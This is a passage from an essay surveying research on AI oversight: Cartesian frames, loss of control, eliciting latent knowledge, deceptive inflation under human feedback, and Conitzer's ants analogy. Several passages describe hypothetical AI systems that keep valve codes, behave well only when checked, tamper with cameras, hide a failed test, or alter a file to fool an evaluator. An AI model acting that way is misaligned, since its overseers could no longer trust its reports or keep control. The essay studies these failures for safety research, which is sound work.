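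When heat is included again, an AI that followed the policy "if the number is prime, say 'prime' without thinking, and otherwise say 'not prime' without thinking" would be right and stay cool in both columns. No row of the table has that pattern, because the only strategy that is always right runs hot. At this level of description, the AI therefore does not observe whether the number is prime.

The AI can find out, in the ordinary sense, whether the number is prime, but it can't act on the answer and leave everything else as it would have been after a lucky guess. The two cool strategies prevent this. Without them, the remaining four rows contain every pattern again, all of them hot, and the AI observes primality even in the fine description. Extra options can therefore take away an agent's ability to observe something, though they never reduce what it can ensure or control.

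### The valve codes as a frame

The following application of the formalism to oversight is an inference, not a result in this literature. Suppose the head of the water department chooses between two repair routes, A and B, and the planner determines who holds the valve codes afterwards.

| | Planner returns the codes | Planner keeps the codes |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | A, department holds the codes | A, planner holds the codes |
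| Route B | B, department holds the codes | B, planner holds the codes |

She describes an outcome only as "route A" or "route B", which makes the two columns identical. Garrabrant and colleagues treat identical columns as one state of the environment, because the difference between them affects nothing in the frame. The table then has two rows and one column. In this coarse frame, the only events that could go either way are that the repair takes route A and that it takes route B, and she controls both.

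If we swap the roles in that frame, so that the planner is the agent and she is its environment, the planner's two options have identical results. The planner therefore has, in effect, a single option, like the powerless bystander in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*.

The fine frame has four outcomes and therefore fourteen events that could go either way. She controls two of them, the same two as before. The planner controls the event "the department holds the codes". That event contains one outcome from each row, so neither of her options ensures or prevents it.

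She does control the route, since by the theorem the two levels agree about it. But the event she no longer controls contains one outcome from the fibre of route A and one from the fibre of route B. Because it doesn't consist of whole fibres, no event in *V* matches it, and she can't express in her own concepts that she has lost any control.

Suppose she had a third option, to take route A and have her own staff reset the codes when the crew leaves. In the fine frame, that row reads "A, department holds the codes" in both columns, so she could ensure that the department holds them. In the coarse frame, the row duplicates route A, or looks like a worse version of the same repair if resetting the codes has a drawback that her terms include, so she would probably cross it off.

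The prime-number example shows a limit on what an overseer can learn from a planner's record. A conditional policy has the same results as a constant one whenever its condition holds, so a planner that returns the codes only when somebody is going to check has the same record on checked jobs as one that always returns them. The two might still differ in some trace, such as the time the planner spends working out whether anyone will check, which corresponds to the heat, but an overseer whose description leaves out that trace cannot tell them apart.

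### How much the lost control matters

"Ensure" may be too strict a standard, since she can't ensure that the town has water either if the environment includes earthquakes. She could set earthquakes aside with an operation that Garrabrant and colleagues call *assuming*, which deletes some columns from a frame. She could also use it to delete the column in which the planner keeps the codes. The department would then hold the codes whatever she did, but only because she had assumed it. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on the planner, and a planner with even a slight use for the codes would keep them every time. The framework has no probabilities that could express a middle position, and Garrabrant and colleagues list them as future work.

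It is also easy to find something she doesn't control. Adding the colour of the crew's gloves to the description gives the fine frame another event that she can neither ensure nor prevent. This loss of control matters only if the value of the outcome varies within the fibre.

*Cartesian Frames* gives an example of a harmless case. Someone may ask for chocolate or not, and the world supplies apples or oranges, sometimes with chocolate. Her enjoyment is 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. If outcomes are described only by her enjoyment, the four states of the environment reduce to two, with chocolate and without. She can't control which fruit she gets, but this doesn't matter to her because the coarse description records exactly what she cares about. The overseer's terms, by contrast, record what used to vary from one repair to the next and were never designed to match what the overseer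 cares about.

Garrabrant and colleagues connect coarse and fine frames to a problem that the statistician Leonard Savage raised about "small worlds", the simplified decision problems that people can manage. The best act in a small world may not be the best in a larger one, which the person may lack the concepts to describe. The formalism makes this problem precise but does not solve it. Where the fibre condition fails, the person needs to know something about who picks the details.

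There is one way to coarsen a detailed outcome but many ways to fill in a coarse one, so a step from *V* back to *W* needs a rule that selects one detailed outcome from each fibre. For the two repair routes there are four such rules: return the codes always, never, only after route A, or only after route B. In the construction that Garrabrant and colleagues use, the environment chooses the rule. The overseer's environment includes the planner, so the planner can influence the outcome through choices that an approved plan leaves open.

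### Control as setting and getting goals

Much writing on AI takes "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer constrain an AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes such writing for rarely defining control, and defines it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, or whether they win a fair lottery, because they can't win one reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states, so it corresponds to an event in a Cartesian frame.

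Chin and colleagues' account differs from the frames in two ways. Their "reliably" is weaker than "whatever the environment does", and they let the context determine how reliable is enough. That suits practice better, since an overseer could call a system reliable if it returns the codes on nearly every job. They also count *setting* goals as part of control, whereas a frame takes the events as given.

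They name four requirements for control. An entity must be able to set its goals and reset them when circumstances change. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. If parts of its system pursue their own goals, those goals must fit with its higher ones. The system also needs *requisite variety*, the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's term for a range of responses wide enough to counter whatever the environment does. A heating system lacks it if the heater is too weak for a blizzard or the thermostat measures the temperature only once a year.

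Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do from what it will do, and only what it will do counts towards requisite variety. Suppose the water department employs a technician who can reset valve controllers, but the approval form offers only route A and route B. The department could reset the controllers but never does, so the frame has no third row for that option.

Chin and colleagues call an entity in control if it sets only plausible goals and has a system that can reliably reach each of them. By this definition, an overseer whose only goals are water, cost and days is in control if she achieves all three, even if the planner keeps the codes. The definition can therefore miss the same details as the coarse frame. It works better when it includes her higher goals. She presumably wants to keep the town supplied for years, and without the codes she won't be able to close the valves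 remotely at the next burst. The loss of control then shows up as a failure to reach a goal she did set, but only long after the repair is finished.

They don't regard every gap in control over details as a loss. A delivery company decides which parcels go where and leaves the driving to its drivers. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep. Tighter control over details can even weaken control over the larger goal, as when managers restrict skilled staff so much that they can't find good solutions. An overseer who insisted on settling every detail of a repair would have the same problem. But the company can leave the driving to its drivers because their goals and its own agree wherever they overlap. The head of the water department has no such assurance about the codes, which affect what she can do next time.

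Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. If the planner resets the codes during the repair and nobody stores the new ones, neither the department nor the planner can operate the valves remotely. This would not count as loss of control under a definition that covers only an AI escaping its limits, although the town is as badly off as before.

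They treat lack of detail as a failure of sensing. Their example is a truck driver without his glasses, who can see other vehicles but not a child running into the road. The comparison fits an overseer who would understand the fact about the codes if she saw it. It fits less well when the overseer lacks the concept itself, since the driver knows what a child is.

### Which systems count as agents

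Anything can play the agent in a Cartesian frame, so the rows could represent the planner or the weather. The table for the repair is the same whether the planner keeps the codes because it has a use for them or because nobody changed a default setting. Distinguishing these cases requires a test for agency.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent causally, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as a valve would, but it is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

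Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese lies in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. Now move the cheese, so that it lies on the right with probability only 0.1, and let the mouse learn this over repeated trials. The two figures swap, and a mouse that wants cheese starts going left. To record this, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable, such as the mouse's position, a second "mechanism" variable that fixes how the first one behaves. The mouse counts as an agent because its decision rule responds to the mechanisms for the ice and the cheese.

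Whether a system counts as an agent depends on what one includes in it. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat carries on as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of AI systems trained by trial and error. The training process adapts to a changed world, but the policy, once frozen, generally does not.

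Who controls the outcome also depends on how one labels the variables. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method finds an agent in the mouse example when some variables are labeled "mechanism", but finds none in essentially the same causal model without the labels. The paper's own definition avoids this arbitrariness by using ordinary causal models, which have no such labels.

An overseer could test why the planner keeps the valve codes by making them useless for later jobs, telling the planner, and seeing whether it still keeps them. If it returns them, it had been keeping them for their use in those jobs. An overseer whose model has no variable for the codes can't set up this test or notice its result. The objection about labels doesn't help her, because it concerns how to mark variables already in the model.

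In 2014, the philosopher Christian List argued that agents have real alternatives at the coarse level, where we speak of people and their choices, even if physics leaves only one possible future for each exact physical state. A person's psychological state is compatible with many physical states, and these can lead to different actions. List's view is compatible with Garrabrant's theorem, on which descriptions at the two levels never contradict each other about control. Cartesian frames assume that the agent chooses freely among its options at every level, so they don't address whether physics allows it. If List is right, the overseer really does choose between routes A and B, but her list of alternatives may still be incomplete.

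### Whether "power grab" and "lock-in" are too vague

So far, the fine description has been enough to determine who holds the codes, even when the overseer's was not. Richard Ngo, who writes on AI alignment, doubts that larger questions about control have such clear answers. In an online exchange about research on the long-term future, he listed concepts he considers too vague to be of much use, including "human power grabs", in which people use AI to seize power, and "lock-in", in which some set of values comes to rule permanently. He expects it to be very unclear how responsible the AI systems involved in a power grab are for it. He also thinks the question of whether lock-in has happened will most likely have no clear "yes" or "no" answer.

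For example, a town might pass a permanent ordinance that the water department must hold the valve codes. Forty years later, the department still holds the codes, but it no longer controls the valves because a regional system that doesn't use codes now operates them. If someone had asked in advance whether the department's control was "locked in", there would have been no good answer.

His critic in the exchange agreed that people need better concepts for lock-in but did not agree that power grabs are hopelessly unclear. Alignment might turn out to be easy, in which case AI systems would help to seize power only because people had trained them to. Alternatively, the people who build a very capable system might have no ambition to seize power, and the system might seize it by itself. The critic finds both pure cases very plausible and thinks the distinction is useful because some technical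 measures against misaligned AI do nothing about ambitious people, and vice versa. The critic grants that outsiders may often be unable to tell which case they are in, but still considers the cases different.

Ngo conceded that he had not fully argued his claim about power grabs and said that the best argument would be a developed theory of them. The underlying disagreement is about what vague concepts can do. The critic thinks everyday concepts are enough to identify a new risk, even if solving it takes better ones. Ngo doesn't think identifying a risk can be cleanly separated from solving it, and he distrusts conclusions that a single overlooked consideration could reverse.

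In terms of frames, the critic describes a fact that exists in *W* and is missing from the observer's *V*. Ngo worries that even a complete description might not contain a fact of the form "the humans did it" or "the AI did it". Cartesian frames can represent both situations. Suppose the codes leave the department only if a town official asks the planner to hold on to them and the planner agrees. Either of them can prevent the loss, but neither can ensure it alone. The pair, treated as one agent, can do both and so controls whether the loss happens. Everyone could know every fact about this case and still disagree about whether the official or the planner took the codes.

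Such mixed cases don't refute the critic, who needs only that pure cases are possible and that people would handle them differently. How common mixed cases will be is an empirical question, and neither side offered evidence on it. The head of the water department can make some progress without an answer. Whether her department can ensure that it holds the codes is a well-defined question in either case, and if her staff reset the codes themselves, that protects against both the official and the planner.

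## Details the overseer has a concept for but cannot see

Suppose the head of the water department adds two questions to her approval form: whether the crew will disinfect the pipe, and whether her department will hold the valve codes afterwards. The four outcomes that used to share one description now each have their own. But she still has to answer the questions, and the answers are latent facts, meaning that they bear on her judgement but she can't observe them directly. The pipe will be two metres underground, and she can't try the codes before the repair.

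The planner may well have information about these details. It has to represent whether the pipe is clean to predict water quality, and which passwords work to predict how the valves will respond. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it has worked out about such facts. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and illustrated it with the example of a diamond in a vault.

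### The diamond and the camera

The vault has too many sensors and moving parts for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera's recent footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will record next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted footage they would rate highest.

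People like footage in which the diamond sits on its pedestal. The system can produce it by locking the door when a thief approaches, but also by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera, and a thorough search will consider those plans too. All futures with the same footage lie in one fibre. The owner knows what a missing diamond is, but she can't tell from the footage that hers is missing. The predictor's calculations must somehow reflect the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't predict that the camera will go on showing a diamond after the real one has gone.

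Christiano and colleagues support installing more cameras but don't want to rely on them. A capable enough system may find a plan that gets past every sensor, and they think it would be dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. They would rather ask the system whether the diamond is still there. To make that possible, developers add a second output to the predictor, called a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language.

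The problem is meant to cover only concrete questions with clear answers, where the system has the relevant information and still answers wrongly. It leaves borderline cases, such as whether a chipped diamond is still the same diamond, for later.

### Two reporters with the same training record

Developers can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they know. They might let a weak AI system run the vault, so that its attempts at tampering are clumsy enough that anyone who watches the footage can tell what happened. They would then hope that the reporter keeps answering correctly when a stronger system takes over.

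Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A *direct translator* translates the predictor's representation of the vault into human concepts. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person would conclude from them.

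| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | a diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it | an empty pedestal | no | no |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage | a diamond | no | yes |

Training covers only situations like the first two rows, where the reporters agree. If people mislabel even a few training examples, the simulator does better than the translator, because it reproduces their mistakes. But a simulator doesn't help the vault's owner detect a plan that fools the camera, because it gives her a reassuring answer as well.

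### Why the simulator may be easier to learn

Training may favour the translator, because the predictor has already computed where the diamond is, but this depends on how much each reporter has to contain.

Let *S* be the set of possible courses of events as a person describes them, and *S*′ the set as the AI system describes them. The person assigns a probability *P* to each course of events in *S*, and a function *O* gives the footage each would produce. The system has its own versions, *P*′ and *O*′. A translator also needs an ontology translation, a map *c* : *S*′ → *S* that expresses the system's description in the person's concepts. The translator infers what is probably happening in *S*′, applies *c*, and gets the answer from the result.

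The simulator doesn't need *c*. It takes the footage *O*′(*s*′) that the system predicts and works out which courses of events in *S* would explain it, which gives the probabilities

*c*\*(*s*′) = *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *O*′(*s*′))

Fake footage looks the same as footage of a safe diamond, so *c*\* gives the same result for both situations, even though the map *c* distinguishes them.

Specifying *c*\* takes only *P* and *O*, which together make up the person's model of the world. That model may be fairly simple, because people look for simple accounts that predict what they see, but *c* has no similar reason to be simple. If training favours the simpler of two functions that fit the data equally well, it may produce the simulator even if all the labels are correct.

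Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor that represents the world as low-level physics. To say how many people are in a room, a translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, and then to solid bodies and people. Each layer can make the translator longer, while the length of the simulator depends only on the human model. Suppose simulating a person's reasoning takes a million lines of code. A translator might take 100,000 lines if the predictor already represents solid bodies and ten million if it represents fields. A preference for short programs then selects the translator in the first case and the simulator in the second.

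These figures are invented, and the argument is only suggestive. The person and the system describe the same world, so anyone who has the system's model and *c* already knows a lot about the person's model. That overlap might make *c* easier to specify than it looks.

### Attempts to make training prefer the translator

ARC studies proposals for ELK as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a plausible situation in which that training would produce a bad reporter. One such situation, however unlikely, is enough to defeat the proposal, because ARC wants a method that still works for systems far more capable than today's. The counterexamples therefore show that a method can fail but give little evidence of how often it would.

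An obvious thing to try is collecting better data by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool her colleagues, and then label the footage herself. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while her colleagues check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and see nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the colleagues now gives wrong answers in training, but one that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred, still gets everything right. It fails only later, when the system exploits some fact about transistors that no person knows.

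Developers could also penalise reporters for the time they take. This could favour a translator, which can reuse the predictor's work, over a simulator, which has to reason from the footage afresh for every question. Christiano and colleagues thought this was more promising than their other ideas. The penalty fails if reasoning like a person is easy on the training examples, or if the predictor is so large that looking up the answer takes longer than simulating someone. However, they couldn't rule out that some set of training examples would be hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage.

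Another idea is to penalise a reporter for using the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond. The counterexample is a careful thief who first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and will steal it only if nobody can notice. Once he has rigged the camera, the predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether he will take it. Pressure to answer early therefore favours a reporter that reports what people will believe.

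In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, though most proposals explored approaches its researchers had already considered. In one prize-winning idea, a thief raises a picture of the room in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the picture goes up between two frames. A translator reports the theft every time, while a simulator reports it nine times and then reports that the diamond is safe, although hardly anything has changed in the vault.

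Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change suddenly when the world has changed little. The natural way to measure change in the world is by how much the predictor's internal state has changed. But if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" barely alters its state even though the world it describes is very different. The penalty would then fall on a translator, because its answers would change sharply.

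Other entrants wanted to reward a reporter when its answers help a second AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. True answers should be more useful than a person's guesses. However, people can't check the answers to many questions, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, and a reporter could use those answers as a code. ARC gave prizes to proposals that blocked the simplest codes, but believed that more elaborate ones could still work.

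### The impossibility theorem

ARC's counterexamples are informal, and each defeats a particular family of methods. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general result about training based only on a system's behaviour. They state it using causal influence diagrams, graphs with three kinds of node. Chance nodes represent facts about the world, decision nodes represent what the system does, and utility nodes represent what training rewards. Arrows show what influences what, and an arrow into a decision shows what the system can observe when it decides.

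The main example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather. It receives a question *Q* and a report with measurements *M*₁, *M*₂ and *M*₃ of temperature, rainfall and wind, and its decision *D* is the answer. The variable *Y* is whether the sun was shining. The report doesn't include *Y*, but the system can make a good guess at it because sunshine influences the measurements. The developers see only this report. They can reward the right answer about temperature, but the reward *U* can't depend directly on *Y*, so the diagram has no arrow from *Y* to *U*.

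A *truthful* answer gives the actual value of *Y*. An *honest* answer gives the value that is most probable according to the system's own model *A*. So the answer *y* is honest if, for every other possible value *ŷ*,

P*_A_*(*Y* = *y* | what the system observes) ≥ P*_A_*(*Y* = *ŷ* | what the system observes)

Here a system "believes" whatever its model makes most probable, whether or not it has a mind. Honesty and truthfulness can differ. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest but false call. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly thinks that someone has bribed them, so he overrules them and honestly makes the wrong call.

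If the observations always determine the value of *Y*, and the system's model is accurate enough to give the true value a probability above one half, the system's best guess is always the true answer. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the task, a capable enough system has such a model. Developers therefore seem able to get honesty by rewarding true answers.

The difficulty comes from the evaluator, *E*, who decides which answers are true. Suppose training rewards answers that match *E*'s best guess. An *evaluation simulator* is a system that always gives the answer *E* would accept. ARC's human simulator is one example, but *E* could also be a machine.

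If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every system that does as well as possible in training is dishonest. For example, inspectors might pass every pipe that looks clean, including some that carry bacteria. A capable system learns to answer "clean" whenever a pipe looks clean, even when its own model implies that the pipe is probably contaminated. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect, because the system can't predict them.

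The impossibility theorem covers the more favourable case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. The proof compares a goal *U*, which rewards the most probable answer given what the system observes, with a goal *Ũ*, which rewards the answer the evaluator would give.

1. In every training situation the evaluator is right, so both goals reward the same answers and the same behaviour is best for both.
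2. In some situation outside training the evaluator is wrong. There, the answer that earns full reward under *Ũ* earns nothing under *U*.
3. Take a system that pursues *Ũ* everywhere. By step 1 it does as well as possible in training, and by step 2 it gives a dishonest answer outside it.
4. If the training method is indifferent between systems that do equally well in training, it may produce this one.

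In the water example, developers might train a reporter on 10,000 repairs with open trenches, all of which the inspectors judged correctly. An honest reporter and an evaluation simulator would both score 10,000 out of 10,000. They would differ only on closed trenches, where the inspectors can be wrong.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is consistent with a training method that produces an honest system 999 times in 1,000, so it doesn't show that training will produce an evaluation simulator, or even that this is likely. The result of Cross and colleagues, that some catastrophic value function can pass any test of average accuracy, is limited in the same way.

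It also applies only to methods that do not favour one equally successful system over another. Penalties on length or computing time do favour some systems, so it does not cover ARC's proposals for making training favour the translator, but nobody knows whether those proposals would favour the right reporter. Friedl and colleagues suggest giving feedback on more than behaviour by using interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model represents from its internal activity.

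Developers can also extend what the evaluator can check. Friedl and colleagues recall that astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and that the planet remained a latent fact until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. Similarly, a water department can dig up a pipe to inspect it. But it cannot dig up every pipe, and the theorem applies if the evaluator errs in even one kind of situation outside training.

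Financial incentives don't solve the problem either. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. That works because the bidders already have preferences and the auctioneer gives the winner the object. Training for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), by contrast, has to shape the system's goals so that it answers honestly later, when no reward depends on its answer.

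Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that each question refers to exactly one variable. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a planner that has no variable for what the overseer calls "disinfected". Some supporting results, including the one about predictable mistakes, further assume that an answer doesn't affect anything that bears on the system's reward. This assumption often fails in oversight, because the overseer uses the answer to decide what to build.

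### Training on partly observed behaviour

So far the planner's behaviour has been fixed and only the reporter has been trained. In practice, developers often train a system's behaviour directly on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If these people see only part of what the system does, they reward what looks good to them.

Lang and Forré build on *When Your AIs Deceive You*, which Lang published with other colleagues in 2024. That paper identifies two ways such training can go wrong. In *deceptive inflation*, a system makes its work look better than it is. In *overjustification*, it spends effort on proving that good work is good, which makes the work itself worse.

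Suppose a planner can carry out a repair in any of three ways, and an evaluator rates each from the report she receives.

| What the planner does | True worth | Worth in the evaluator's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Disinfects the pipe and sends a short report | 10 | 7 |
| Disinfects the pipe and films every step for the evaluator | 8 | 8 |
| Skips disinfection and leaves a failed water test out of the report | 2 | 9 |

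The first option is best for the town, but the evaluator marks it down because a short report leaves her in doubt. Training on her ratings selects the third option, which is deceptive inflation. If the planner could not hide the failed test, training would select the second option, which is overjustification. The filming leaves the town two points worse off, and its only benefit is to make the evaluator more confident.

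Some arithmetic shows why at least one of these distortions must appear. Let *E*⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overrates a system's behaviour and *E*⁻ the average amount by which she underrates it. Then

apparent worth − true worth = *E*⁺ − *E*⁻

The behaviour that training selects looks at least as good as the truly best behaviour. If it is actually worse, the left side of the equation is larger for it, so *E*⁺ is higher, *E*⁻ is lower, or both. In the table, hiding the test raises *E*⁺ from 0 to 7 and lowers *E*⁻ from 3 to 0.

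Lang and Forré also cite experiments with simulated evaluators. In one, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the system had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad, and the system learned to approach the ghost. In another, a language model altered a file so that the evaluator would believe the model had completed a checklist.

### Interpreting ratings by what the evaluator believed

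The robot hand that hovered in front of a ball got good ratings from people who thought it was holding the ball. Those ratings are misleading if developers apply them to hovering, but accurate if they apply them to grasping. Lang and Forré therefore propose that if developers know what an evaluator believed had happened, they can treat her rating as a rating of that behavior.

As before, λ(ξ) lists the strengths of the features she cares about in a course of events ξ. Write ε(*o*) for the strengths that she *believes* are present when she sees an observation *o*, and *R* for how much she likes each feature. Then

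true worth of ξ = sum over features of λ(ξ) × *R*
her rating of *o* = sum over features of ε(*o*) × *R*

Developers know the ratings and want to find *R*. In an example with two features, the evaluator values a working main at 5 and contamination at −8. She rates three repairs.

| Repair | What happened (λ) | What she believes (ε) | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | works, clean: (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 5 |
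| 2 | works, contaminated: (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 5 |
| 3 | works, contaminated: (1, 1) | (1, 1) | −3 |

She missed the contamination in repair 2 and noticed it in repair 3, so she rated two equally contaminated repairs 5 and −3. These ratings look contradictory to developers who assume she was rating what actually happened. A least-squares fit averages the two ratings and values such repairs at 1. That makes the value of contamination 1 − 5 = −4, half as bad as she considers it.

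Developers who use ε get consistent data. Repair 1 shows that a working main is worth 5, and repair 3 shows that contamination is worth −3 − 5 = −8. They can then work out that repair 2 is really worth −3, although she rated it 5.

The method fails without repair 3, because she would have rated only repairs that she believed to be clean, and any value for contamination, even a positive one, would fit her ratings. Lang and Forré define the *ambiguity* as every difference in true worth that comes from changing *R* without changing any of her ratings. It disappears if the features of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of feature combinations that she has believed to be present in some observation. She must therefore sometimes recognise every fault that can occur, but she doesn't have to recognise it every time. In Lang and Forré's own example, an evaluator overlooks a security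 flaw in one piece of code, but the developers can still recover her values if she spots such a flaw in another.

Background knowledge can replace some observations. Lang and Forré describe a robot hand and a button on a grid of four squares, filmed from below, so that the evaluator can't tell the upper row from the lower one. Her ratings would fit the theory that she likes the hand to press the button in one arrangement but not in its mirror image. If the developers assume that she doesn't care which way up the scene is, they can rule out that theory, which removes the ambiguity.

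### When an ontology translation is enough

The repair needs λ and ε, and nobody has a full list of the features that a person cares about. Lang and Forré therefore allow developers to work with a different set of features, such as the internal activations of a large AI model. Write λ̂ and ε̂ for the versions of λ and ε in that model's features. The developers need a linear ontology translation Ψ, a fixed set of weighted sums that turns the model's features into the evaluator's, with

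Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) and Ψ(ε̂(*o*)) = ε(*o*)

The first equation means that the model's features contain hers. The second means that the translation also reproduces her beliefs, including her mistakes. If Ψ exists, some weighting of the model's features gives both her ratings and the true worth of every course of events, whether or not the developers know Ψ.

But a translation alone doesn't remove the ambiguity and can add to it. Suppose the model has separate features for contamination from mud and contamination from bacteria, while the evaluator has only "contamination". Ψ adds the two together. If the only contaminated repair she recognised involved mud, her rating of it would be enough to determine the value of contamination in her features, because all contamination is the same to her. It would not determine the value of bacteria in the model's features, so developers who use those features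 also need a repair in which she recognised bacteria. Lang and Forré prove that the true worth can be recovered if a translation exists *and* the ratings leave no ambiguity in the model's features.

For practical use, they suggest taking λ̂ from a very capable model that sees everything and ε̂ from a version of it that sees things as the evaluator does. Developers would find the weights that best predict the evaluator's ratings from ε̂ and apply the same weights to λ̂. If she is only missing information, showing the model exactly what she saw may be enough. If she also lacks skill, developers might tell the model to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it.

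This makes the human simulator useful, since ε̂ is supposed to reproduce the evaluator's mistakes while λ̂ avoids them. Lang and Forré consider the construction of ε̂ the most speculative part of their proposal, which they have not tested in experiments. Telling a model to think like a person may change what it writes without changing its internal activations in the same way. An earlier version of a model may also have different blind spots from the evaluator's. Lang and Forré mention one encouraging result, in which a model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments developed activations that helped predict the brain activity of people doing the same task.

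### Reading knowledge from a model's activations

Both Lang and Forré's proposal and the search for a direct translator depend on whether people can extract a model's knowledge from its activations. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to examples with known answers. Lang and Forré cite studies from 2023 in which researchers could sometimes use such probes to determine whether a statement was true even when the model's own output was false. Others have used probes to detect harmful requests and the triggering of a hidden "backdoor" that makes a model misbehave.

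These results are evidence against the worry that a model's knowledge is inaccessible whenever its answers are wrong, but they don't settle which reporter a probe resembles. If researchers fit a probe to 1,000 statements that people judge correctly, "true" and "people think it is true" have the same labels, so the probe could have learned either. Adding 50 common misconceptions would distinguish the two, because a probe for popular belief would get all 50 wrong. But a probe for what experts believe would still pass, just as a simulator of a more thorough person passes ARC's test with the hundred software weaknesses.

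Researchers have recently tried more flexible tools and harder tests. Friedl and colleagues point to "activation oracles", a 2025 method that trains language models to explain activations, and to "quirky" language models, which let researchers test whether a method can extract knowledge that a model's answers don't reveal. They want more models with deliberately hidden knowledge, and more studies of whether honesty on easy questions carries over to hard ones. Researchers who build such a test know what the method should find, but they often don't know this for a new planner.

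The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* sets the narrower goal of distinguishing predictions that the diamond will really stay from predictions that it will only appear to stay. An overseer could use a tool that did this even without a full translation of the planner's knowledge. The head of the water department would need only a warning that the planner expects a repair to pass inspection for an unusual reason, and she could send someone to open the trench.

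## Details the overseer has no concept for

Inspecting a plan's details helps an overseer only if she knows what to look for. Imagine the head of a town's waterworks in 1800, who has a planner far ahead of her time. She judges water by how it looks, tastes and smells, and has no concept of germs. The planner proposes adding a little chlorine to the supply. To her, this means spending money to make clear water smell worse, so she rejects the plan, and people keep dying of diseases she wants to prevent. A truthful planner could tell her that fewer people would die, but she would have to take its word for it, because nothing in her world model connects chlorine with illness.

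### Humans who serve ants

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer thinks that a superintelligent AI, one whose abilities far exceed ours in every field, would often make plans with relevant details that people have no concepts for. Conitzer (2025) argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that such a system would have options that no human has thought of and that human concepts fit awkwardly at best. He can't give a direct example, because to describe such an option he would have to have thought of it. So he imagines humans who serve ants, and asks what they would have to do to count as aligned by the ants' own concepts. He works through the possibilities in short memoirs by these humans, who live under different rules in each.

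In one memoir, the humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms, drop the anteaters next to ant colonies and spear them there. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants first. The ants would consider this worse than having no humans around, but they could not have foreseen it, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards because they cannot grasp what an anteater farm is. Conitzer contrasts this with the usual cautionary tale of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, which people can foresee.

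Forbidding any action the ants could not recognise is an obvious remedy, but it also rules out useful actions. In the memoir that tries this, the humans may study whatever they like and act on what they learn within that limit. When a deadly fungus appears, they identify it and steer infected ants away from the colony, which ants can recognise. They may not develop an antifungal drug, because it is too far beyond what ants could understand, and many colonies collapse. The rule may not stop the abuses it was meant to prevent, either. Humans could steer ants towards an anteater in order to kill the anteater at the last moment. The coarse description "a human redirects an ant" covers both this and steering infected ants away from the colony.

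The last memoir describes a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which decides what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It gave up asking the ants long ago and has decided that they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand the offer would be a different kind of creature. The Council might instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but that would mostly express the humans' opinion of what is good for ants.

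### The dilemma, premise by premise

Applied to a planner and an overseer, the memoirs support the following argument.

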